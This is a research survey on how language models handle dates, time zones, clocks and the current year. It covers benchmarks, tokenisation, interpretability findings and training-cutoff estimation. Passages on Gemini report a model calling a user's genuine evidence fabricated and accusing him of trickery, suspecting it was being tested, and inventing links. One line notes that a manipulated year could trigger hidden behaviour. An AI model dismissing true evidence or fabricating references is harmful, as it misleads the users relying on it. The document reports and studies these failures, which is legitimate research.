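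## Tests of calendar and clock reasoning in language models

One tax question can show that a model makes mistakes with dates, but not how often. Researchers measure the error rate with benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers. Most of the questions below supply every date the model needs, so the model only has to calculate, and it hardly matters what year it assumes it is.

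### CivilTime-Bench

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), published in November, introduces CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark for local time and its exceptions. Its opening example is 1:59 AM plus one minute on the night the clocks go forward. The answer is 3:00 AM, because the hour after 1:59 is missing. In New York on 8 March 2026, the calculation went like this:

1. New York was at UTC−5, so 01:59 was 06:59 UTC.
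2. One minute later, it was 07:00 UTC.
3. New York moved to UTC−4 at that instant, so its clocks showed 03:00.

The benchmark's correct answer is 2026-03-08T03:00:00-04:00. A model that adds the minute but keeps the old offset will write 02:00 at UTC−5. That is the same instant, but no clock in New York should have shown 02:00 that night, so the answer scores zero, with no partial credit.

The questions come in 11 types, including these:

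- Three types cover clock changes. The time may fall in a missing hour, or in a repeated hour where the question specifies the first or second occurrence. In the third type, the model has to give both possible moments or decline to answer.
- Offset questions add minutes to a local time, sometimes in places whose offset is not a whole number of hours. Kathmandu is at UTC+5:45, so noon UTC is 17:45 there.
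- Date line questions convert between places such as Honolulu (UTC−10) and Kiritimati (UTC+14), which are 24 hours apart. An hour after 23:30 on 30 December 2025 in Honolulu, it was 00:30 on 1 January 2026 in Kiritimati.
- ISO week questions use the international numbering of weeks, which start on Monday. Week 1 is the week with the year's first Thursday. 1 January 2021 was a Friday, so it belongs to week 53 of 2020.

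Other types involve working days, time ranges and phrases such as "two Fridays from now".

A program generated 60,011 training questions and 10,000 evaluation questions, and calculated the answers with a Python time-zone library. The other 500 evaluation questions, a set called HumanTime-500, resemble everyday requests about billing cutoffs, meetings and log files. GPT-5 Pro wrote these questions and three people checked them.

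The study tested five small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (weights) and two inexpensive commercial models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the percentage of HumanTime-500 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Question only | With format instructions | With eight examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 | No comparable result |
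| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 | No usable result |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 28.8 | 42.2 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 | Not tried |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 | Not tried |

The first two columns are zero-shot results, where the prompt contained no solved examples. Llama scored zero because it mostly repeated the prompt. It is a base model, without the usual training to follow instructions, so its score does not measure how well it reasons about dates.

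### Wrong format or wrong time

A model can lose a mark by getting the time wrong or by writing the right time in a form the scoring program can't use. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* therefore counts separately how many answers had an acceptable form. Phi-4's results on the 10,000 synthetic questions show why this matters:

| | Question only | With format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Acceptable form, wrong answer | 33.8% | 62.0% |
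| Unacceptable form | 25.4% | 2.2% |

The instructions fixed nearly all the format errors, but Phi-4 got fewer questions right. Most of its badly formatted answers had presumably been wrong already. On HumanTime-500, however, the same instructions raised Phi-4's score from 28.0% to 45.0%, so one set of questions is not enough to judge how many of a model's errors come from formatting.

All of GPT-5-nano's answers to the synthetic questions were in an acceptable format, but 23.1% were wrong. It did badly on questions about missing hours in HumanTime-500. Common mistakes across the models included rounding offsets like Kathmandu's to a whole hour, choosing the wrong occurrence of a repeated hour, and moving the date the wrong way across the date line.

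Some answers counted as wrong may still be correct but written in a different form from the answer key, because the format check accepts any of five forms for any question. For ISO week questions, the synthetic answer key uses week labels such as 2020-W53, while HumanTime-500 uses ordinary dates. A model that answers a HumanTime-500 question with the correct week label passes the format check but is marked wrong.

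### Worked examples and fine-tuning

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt before the question. Here the examples were always of the same type as the question, and they helped the small models a lot. Qwen's score rose from 10.2% to 41.0% with two examples and 51.8% with eight.

The commercial models' scores fall as the number of examples grows, but GPT-5-nano's drop can be explained by missing answers, which the scoring counts as wrong. It scored 76.6% with two examples and 67.8% with eight, and the runs returned answers to 478 of the 500 questions with two examples and 412 with eight. Of the questions it did answer, it got about 80% right with two examples and 82% with eight. The missing questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, but these numbers are no reason to think that extra examples made the model less accurate.

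Fine-tuning on the 60,011 training questions produced the highest scores on the synthetic set, between 74.6% and 86.6% for the four models with usable results. Three of these models also had usable results on HumanTime-500, where they scored only 36.6% to 45.2%. Llama's score dropped the most, from 86.6% to 39.6%.

The most likely explanation is that the models learned to answer questions phrased like those in the training set, which came from the same program as the synthetic test. Phi-4 and Llama did better on HumanTime-500 with eight examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on 60,011 examples. Only Mistral did clearly better after fine-tuning.

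Inconsistencies in the data probably account for part of the fall:

- A model trained to answer ISO week questions with labels will lose marks on the 25 in HumanTime-500 that require dates.
- Another 25 ask for the first day of a week, a type missing from the 10,000 synthetic questions.
- Of the 1,134 synthetic questions about ambiguous times, 964 have an answer key that lists the same time twice or its equivalent. If the training questions have the same flaw, which is likely, they taught models to repeat one time when they should give two. HumanTime-500 has 50 questions of this type.

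Together these make up 100 of the 500 questions, so they could lower a score by at most 20 points. The smallest fall was 36.2 points, so at least 16.2 points of each fall reflect a failure to apply the training to differently worded requests.

### Dates split into awkward pieces

Researchers have suggested that some date errors begin with how a model receives the date, before it does any arithmetic. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, tested 12 models on 190 questions with dates in seven formats. The models got 57% right when dates were written like "1616, April 23" but 31% to 34% when they used the day of the year, as in 113/1616. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, got 63% right.

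These scores are now mainly of historical interest. People easily make the same mistakes, and the test's own answer key contains one. For the date six months before day 273 of 2040, the key gives 30 March. The correct answer is 29 March, because 2040 is a leap year and day 273 is therefore 29 September.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The tokeniser that splits the text may cut a date at points other than the boundaries between year, month and day. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, give the example of 20250312, which can become 202, 503 and 12. The second piece contains the last digit of the year and the month.

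They measure the damage with a fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10 × (1 if the year, month or day is split) + 0.10 × (1 if separators are lost) + 0.05 × (number of extra tokens) + 0.30 × θ.

Here θ measures how much the tokens differ from the correct year, month and day. It is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. For example, 10271606 (27 October 1606 in American order) should be split into 10, 27 and 1606, but Llama 3 splits it into 102, 716 and 06. F is therefore 0.40, with 0.10 for splitting a component and 0.30 because none of the tokens match. There is no penalty for separators, since the date has none, or for the number of tokens, which is correct.

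A higher fragmentation ratio went with lower accuracy on questions that required finding what was true on a given date. The correlation was −0.61 across six models and four periods, from before 2000 to after 2025, and −0.42 across six date formats. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 71.2% on dates with slashes to 61.2% when the same dates had no separators.

This is moderate evidence at best. Dates in the distant past are split more but also appear less often in training data, and either could explain the errors. The ratio also does not always predict which model does better. Qwen's tokeniser has an average ratio of 0.55 and Llama 3's has 0.29, yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat the slightly larger Llama 3.1 on all three of the benchmark's tasks, including date arithmetic (40.6% to 34.5%).

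Models can also reassemble a date from its pieces. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, at each layer of four Qwen models. The probe had to tell whether two differently written dates were the same day. For dates from 1600 to 2010, it reached 80% accuracy earlier in larger models, halfway through the smallest and a seventh of the way through the largest. This advantage did not extend to dates from 2010 to 2025, for which the three larger models all needed more than half their layers and the smallest never reached 80%.

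A later study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), found that the link between date fragmentation and accuracy varies by language. The researchers translated 750 English questions into four other languages and varied the date formats to make 15,000 questions in all. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic but only −0.17 in English. In English, Chinese and German, a better predictor of accuracy was how neatly the model's activations ordered years along a line. The researchers suggest that models see enough split dates in widely used languages to learn to rejoin them.

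The results are only correlations, and two languages are a small basis for conclusions about others. The test may also have measured more than date skills, since Qwen 3 averaged 41.5% with 4 billion parameters but 16.8% with 14 billion, and GPT-4o did better in Arabic than in English. In an English-language application, awkward tokens are probably a minor cause of date errors, but writing dates with separators is an easy precaution.

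### How a model counts months

Weekdays and months repeat, so a calculation that goes past the last one has to continue from the first. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models represent them in circles. When the researchers plotted activations for the seven weekdays in a suitable plane, the points lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the points for the months.

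To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another weekday's place on the circle and replaced the rest of it with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the circle carries information that the model uses. Llama got 143 of 144 month questions right but only 29 of 49 weekday questions.

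*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months using ordinary addition rather than by moving round a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When the researchers copied the activations representing the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. The circle was present where the model read the month but not where it did the addition. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model can represent August as a point on a circle and still add using ordinary numbers.

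Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of month questions correctly when the step was a year or less, and most of its mistakes occurred when the answer fell in the next year. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as twenty months after October, the transplants often showed that it had computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it to June.

Feucht and colleagues studied one Llama model and tested only counting forwards, so other models may work differently. The model was 97% accurate when adding up to 24 hours to a time but scored 28.8% on HumanTime-500 with format instructions, so simple addition is unlikely to be its main difficulty there. Those questions also require it to know time-zone rules, interpret a request and write the answer in an exact form.

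### Larger models and models that run code

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* describes GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as frontier models, but they are the cheapest versions in families that date from 2025. They already do much better than the small open models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may not have the same weaknesses. The prompting tests also limited each answer to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which leaves little room to work through a problem. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues likewise asked for a direct answer without examples of step-by-step reasoning.

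Larger models may do better, as they did on the tax question, but that question did not involve time zones. CivilTime-Bench does not show whether larger models have closed the gap.

Running code should help even a small model. The synthetic answers came from a Python library, and a model that can call that library does not have to remember when New York changes its clocks or convert 30 to June. It still has to translate the request into code correctly, and its answer will be wrong if the library's time-zone data is out of date, as it was on many Cuban phones in November. CivilTime-Bench does not test models with access to a date library, so its results are weak evidence about them, but they are a good reason not to let a small model calculate local times unaided.

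### Clock faces and calendar images

Reading a clock face requires visual perception as well as simple arithmetic. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand 30 degrees an hour, so misreading a hand's angle by 6 degrees changes the minute hand's reading by one minute and the hour hand's by 12. Confusing the two hands can make the answer wrong by hours.

ClockBench, launched in September 2025, tests clock reading with 180 clock faces. At launch, people read 89.1% correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%, as The Decoder reported. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a score of 50.6% for GPT-5.4 High from Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the best score by September 2026 at 66.7%, which is still more than 20 points below the human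 score.

More reasoning did not reliably help the earlier models. An undated leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists one version of Qwen 3-VL at 39.4% and its "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, at 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 High 11.1%. A possible explanation is that the models misjudged where the hands pointed, since reasoning that starts from the wrong position cannot correct that error.

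Training images may be part of the cause. Watch advertisements usually show 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 72.88% of photographs of real clocks, few of which showed that time. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, also suspect a shortage of training images that show other times. They examined whether fine-tuning could solve the problem for GPT-4.1 and found, by testing it with different clocks, that its ability to generalise was limited, much as HumanTime-500 showed for the models fine-tuned on CivilTime-Bench.

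Some researchers now use general-purpose models to read clocks for them. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, along with a specialised clock reader, to check the time in computer-generated pictures. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) has AI readers report the position of each hand, and scores the picture from those positions instead of the time the reader gives. This distinguishes a misplaced hand from swapped hands or a mistake in converting positions to a time, which a single accuracy score does not do.

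Calendar images pose a different problem, because the model has to find a date in a printed grid and match it to a weekday or count from it. *Lost in Time* (2025) tests both calendars and clocks, and notes that earlier image benchmarks did not specifically target either. ClockBench contains only clocks, so its rising scores are not evidence that models have improved at reading calendars.

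## What year a language model takes it to be

Unlike most of those benchmark questions, many ordinary requests leave out the year. The model's training data, the prompt and any tools can then point to different years. Several of Google's Gemini models have kept giving the year from their training data even after a user told them the date.

### Gemini and the year 2024

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model and told it the date. It replied that the year was 2024 and that Karpathy was trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

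Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. The model's training data ended in 2024, so without the tool it had no way to check what Karpathy had shown it. With search on, it found the day's headlines, accepted the date and apologised. It wrote "My internal clock was wrong", though the model has no clock. The fullest account is BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) gives the same account, but both rely on Karpathy's posts on X, so they are not independent evidence.

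Gemini 2.5 had made the same mistake that spring. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted the reasoning text that the model wrote before its answers. The user's script had printed dates from 2025, which the reasoning text described as "far in the future" and attributed to an error in the computer's clock. The user then told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The explanations in the reasoning text included a typo, a mistaken user, a test and a wrongly set clock, but not that the user was right. The model answered that it was 3 April 2024, according to its "internal system clock".

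The day and month in that answer probably came from the user's message and only the year from training, though the answer looks like a clock reading. Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, gave a similarly mixed answer in May 2025. When a user asked whether it was 2025, the summary gave the right day and month but said the year was 2024, Android Authority (2025) reported. Google later fixed the error.

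Some of these mistakes wasted people's time. Another user in the forum thread describes looking for a fault in the wrong place because the model kept blaming the computer's date. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul reported in January 2026 that the model mistook a 2026 date in a picture of a log for a bug. The user in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* let Google's coding tool add references to a website and found that every link was invented. The model then said it had taken 2026 to be in the future. That may be the cause, but models also invent links for other reasons, and their explanations of their own mistakes are weak evidence.

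Turning on search does not fully solve the problem. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro in February who led the US Department of War. It correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning text had described the search results as looking like satire or an alternate reality. For other questions about the news, the reasoning text suggested that the results were simulated, the system clock was wrong or someone was testing the model. In one case, it treated the date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. jefftk found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, but that the model first spent a lot of time and text on these theories.

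### From anecdotes to a measurement

These reports show that the behaviour happens, but not how often, because people whose model gave the right year had no reason to post about it. Few include the full system prompt, and none compares several models on the same questions.

The year a model gives also depends on the product it runs in. According to replies in the Gemini 2.5 thread, the Gemini app gave the right date while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gave 2024. The app supplies tools such as search, and AI Studio supplies none by default.

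One user in the thread played along with the wrong date and persuaded the model that they came from the future. The user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback* got a similar result after several days of conversation. By then the prompt contained many pages about time travel, so the replies are weak evidence of what the model would do in a new conversation.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* tested whether models doubt that the year is 2026. The test used 800 prompts asking models to summarise documents dated 2026. Another model then checked each response for this doubt, in either the reasoning or the answer. Gemini 3 Flash showed it after its normal fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not.

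To find the cause, the researchers took Gemini 3 Flash as it was before fine-tuning and trained several versions on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, changing only the responses. The doubt persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses. It largely disappeared when the responses came from Olmo's training set, or from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. All these versions had the same pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, so an old training cutoff alone does not explain the doubt.

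Much of the effect came from the 734 prompts for which the Gemini or Olmo response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to cause the doubt, and replacing Gemini's responses to the 734 with Olmo's removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts hardly changed the doubt. Google DeepMind is unsure why, though the remaining Gemini responses may contain milder versions of the same habit. Deleting bad examples of handling dates may therefore not remove the doubt, and a developer may need to add good ones.

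The problem may not be limited to Google's models. A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind post reports, without giving numbers, a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. The June experiments stop at Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still behave this way.

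### The year implied by verb tense

A model's choice of verb tense also implies a current year. A text that says "In 2025 there was" was presumably written during or after 2025, while "In 2025 there will be" suggests an earlier date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare each model's associative current year, which its verb tense implies, with its declarative current year, which it gives when asked.

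To find the associative year, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1950 there" and read the probability of each possible next word. They added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They then repeated this for every year up to 2050. The associative year is the first for which the present and future total is larger than the past total. Here is an example with invented numbers:

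| Prompt | was, were | is, are, will |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 78% | 15% |
| In 2022 there | 58% | 34% |
| In 2023 there | 41% | 50% |
| In 2024 there | 20% | 72% |

This model's associative year is 2023. The test groups present and future together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model tested, the five words together made up more than 90% of the probability on average.

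The shift from past to present and future tense also appeared with other wordings, such as "In the magic show in 2023, there magically". The researchers also tried sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2023". Both the past-tense and present-tense versions became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply in probability there, so the link between years and tenses does not depend on which comes first.

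### Estimating the training cutoff

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 13 base models and found that the associative year was close to the training cutoff. They compared the results with an older method that uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The older method tests a model on versions of the same documents from different months and takes the month with the lowest perplexity as the cutoff. The researchers also tried adding a month to the tense prompt. The table shows six of the models.

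| Model | Actual cutoff | Perplexity method | Associative year | Associative year and month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |
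| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |

Across all 13 models, the average error was 2.71 years for the perplexity method, 0.85 years for the associative year and 0.75 years with the month added. With the month added, more than half of the total error came from OLMo2-7B, which was off by five years, while the other 12 models had an average error of less than five months. Adding the month therefore usually helps, but it can produce a large error without warning.

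The older method was within six months for all five models with a 2020 cutoff. Its errors on the eight newer models ranged from three years to more than five. Web collections contain many old copies of documents, which may cause errors in a method that looks for the best-predicted version.

The associative year was too early for eight models, too late for one and right for four. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so a model's training data contains relatively little text about the last months before its cutoff. This may explain the early estimates. The 13 results are not all independent, because five of the models were trained on the same public text collection and three belong to the Llama 3 family.

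The method could help outsiders estimate the cutoff of a model whose developer has not published one. They would need the probabilities of individual words, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Where the implied year comes from

The researchers traced the associative year to the training text using OLMo2, whose training data is public. Its pre-training has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected, higher-quality text. The researchers counted how often each year appeared with past-tense verbs and with present- or future-tense verbs in samples from each stage, then worked out the year these counts implied.

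| | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' associative years stayed fairly steady within each stage and moved forward from one stage to the next, as the counts did. This is good evidence that models learn the associative year from the tenses people use when they write about each year.

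The models' knowledge of events was a much poorer guide to their 2023 cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics. The answer "PyeongChang" implies a year between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff 4% of the time and one that had been correct earlier 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave a current answer to 25%. A model can therefore use the right tense for 2023 and still name an out-of-date champion or president.

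To see how OLMo2-7B chooses a tense, the researchers copied activations between prompts such as "In 2035, there" and "In 1960, there". They took the activations at the last token of "2035", kept only their component along one direction, and put it at the same position in the 1960 prompt. If that direction carries the relevant information, the model should now continue the 1960 prompt with a present or future verb.

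They found a direction that worked in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, the share of test pairs where the tense should not have changed. Activations from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed to change the tense correctly. But activations from numbers in sums, such as 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789", worked more than 90% of the time in five early layers and much less often in later ones. The early layers seem to treat any four-digit number as a possible year.

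The mechanism resembles factual recall. A model can retrieve "Paris" when it reads "France", and OLMo2 seems to retrieve "past" when it reads "1960". If so, the associative year is only the point where the retrieved tense changes, and the model may not store a single value for the current year that a developer could replace.

### The year a model states

The declarative year develops later in training. van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and took the average of the answers. Base models received versions that they could continue, such as "Today, the year is". The results for OLMo2-1B were:

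| Stage of training | Most common year in the data | Declarative year | Spread between prompts | Probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-training stage | 2008 | 2015 | ±2.3 years | 4.3% |
| Second pre-training stage | 2010 | 2011 | ±15.0 years | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the year the model gave depended heavily on the prompt's wording, although the model's verb tenses already implied 2023. After fine-tuning, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts.

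Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches the model to answer questions or because the examples contain so many mentions of 2023. To separate these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again after removing every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model then gave 2021 for every prompt that produced a year, with an average probability of 19%. In other versions, they shifted every four-digit number up or down by a fixed amount, and the declarative year moved by the same amount. Practice at answering questions makes the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

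The researchers also looked for the parts of OLMo2-7B that produce the declarative year, by switching off a few layers at a time at one position in the prompt. The positions and layers that mattered varied with the prompt's wording. The most influential position was often the first, even when the word there had nothing to do with time. For the associative year, the positions that mattered in the same kind of test were consistently the year itself and the last word of the prompt.

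### Trying to change the year

Developers would like to update the date a model assumes without training a new model. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention that a wrong year could cause mistaken refusals, and that attackers could manipulate the year to trigger hidden behaviour. They tried three ways of changing both of OLMo2-1B's years.

- They put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt. The model in the table below had seen a similar sentence, with the year 2023, during fine-tuning.
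- They fine-tuned the model on data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount.
- They edited a small part of the weights directly. One edit targeted the declarative year and another the associative year.

Each cell gives the declarative year followed by the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit for declarative year | Edit for associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
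| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
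| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The researchers tested the system prompt with every target year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year was right for 94.6% of the 351 targets, and the associative year for 1.7%. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only 12 targets. Without the fine-tuning, the model gave the right year 50.7% of the time.

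Shifted fine-tuning moved the associative year to the target in only one model of eight, the one for 2029. The models for 2041 and 2058 had associative years close to their targets, but this measure records only the first year at which the present and future tenses become more likely than the past. The researchers also scored the models' tenses over the whole range from 1900 to 2250, with zero as the best score. A model that gave both tenses a 50% chance every time would score 0.69, assuming the score uses natural logarithms. The models for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, so they must have strongly preferred the wrong tense for many of the years in that range.

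Editing the weights worked well for the year it targeted and barely changed the other. The edit for the associative year brought it to within six years of every target and scored 0.10 or better on the tenses. The edit used different sentences from those in the test, so it changed more than the response to one phrase. Nobody seems to have tried applying both edits to the same model.

The 94.6% and 1.7% come from a model with only a billion parameters. The researchers also tried the system prompt on larger and newer ones:

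| Model | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Size alone does not predict the result. Qwen3.5-27B's associative year moved to the target more than half the time, so prompting can change it in some models. The low declarative scores for two Gemma models may exaggerate the trouble they have with the task, because the declarative year is an average of their answers. If nine answers are 2100 and one is 2024, the average rounds to 2092 and counts as wrong.

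It is also debatable whether a model told that the year is 1988 should change its verb tenses in this test, because "In 2005 there" could begin a sentence from a text written later. The stated year had little influence on the choice of verb, but the test does not measure how often a chatbot with the correct date in its system prompt would write "In 2025 there will be" to a user in 2026.

### Why telling a model the date sometimes fails

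One sentence in the prompt changed the year that OLMo2 and Qwen3.5 stated, while Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's evidence. The test given to OLMo2 and Qwen3.5 was much easier, because a model can answer "What's the year?" by copying a number from the system prompt. OLMo2 copied 2223 as readily as 2029, so its correct answers are no evidence that it would use the date in other tasks. Gemini 3 had to deal with news and documents that conflicted with its training data, which it could not have resolved by copying a number.

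Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can repeat a fact without relying on it. They put false statements in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the model's answer agreed with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it used the statement as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in its activations but not in its answer.

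Fine-tuning on documents about 10,000 false facts raised the figure from 9% to 86%. It worked less well for statements about events after the training cutoff, which the model still tended to attribute to the prompt. The current date is usually also information from after the cutoff, although the study did not test it and the date in a real prompt is normally true.

Where the date appears may also matter. The experiment put it in the system prompt, while Karpathy and the user of Gemini 2.5 gave it in conversation, where a surprising date is more likely to be a mistake or a joke. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini's reasoning text in jefftk's example mentions that the prompt set the current time and still raises the possibility of a test. Small models sometimes reject the date too. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a study of how the prompt's date affects benchmark scores,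 quotes output from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that called 1 July 1963 invalid because it was before the birth of the computer.

Fine-tuning is probably the most important difference. Google DeepMind removed most of Gemini's doubt about the date by changing the responses in the fine-tuning data. This is also evidence against the idea that an outdated associative year makes a model reject the date. Models learn the associative year in pre-training, and all the versions of Gemini in that experiment shared the same pre-training, but only some doubted the date. However, the researchers did not measure the associative year of those versions, so it may still contribute.

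Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. It advises developers to state that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. The same instruction might help with dates, because a true report from 2026 can contradict what a model learned from data ending in 2024. Users on the forum recommend stating today's date in the prompt or turning on search. Both take little effort, but the forum posts do not measure how well they work.

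### Answering as of an earlier date

Researchers sometimes need a model to ignore what it learned about events after a certain date. For example, someone testing a model as a stock forecaster might ask it to predict last year's prices using only information from before that year. If the model has memorized the real prices, it will do much better on this test than it would at predicting next year's prices.

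In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) called this temporal leakage and measured how often it happens with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For questions about share prices and news events, they first asked without a date restriction to check that the model knew the answer, because a model can't leak what it doesn't know. They then told it to assume an earlier date and asked again.

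In the share price test, the prompt set the date to a day in or after September 2022 and asked for the price one year after that date. An answer within 3% of the real price counted as leakage. With no further warning, the leakage rate was 86.6% for GPT-4o and Claude and 36.2% for Gemini. An instruction not to use later information reduced the rates to 7.2% for GPT-4o, 43.9% for Claude and 5.9% for Gemini.

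The low rates need careful interpretation, because even a model with no leakage would sometimes guess within 3% of the right price by luck. GPT-4o also seems to have avoided the right price by forecasting poorly. The average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491 when it received the instruction. Testing an investment strategy requires forecasts that are realistic for the assumed date, so wild guesses are no more useful than leaked answers.

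In another test, models had to give the exact dates of unexpected events, such as disasters, with the current date set to a week, a month or a year before the event. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the correct date for each setting, in that order.

| Model | Told the assumed date | Also told not to use later information | Asked to check its answer for later information |
|---|---|---|---|
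| GPT-4o | 67.3 / 34.0 / 12.1 | 38.0 / 9.5 / 3.5 | 34.1 / 22.3 / 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 / 34.8 / 27.9 | 26.7 / 5.3 / 1.9 | 2.7 / 4.2 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4 / 96.6 / 86.1 | 97.7 / 94.4 / 71.7 | 20.0 / 7.1 / 3.8 |

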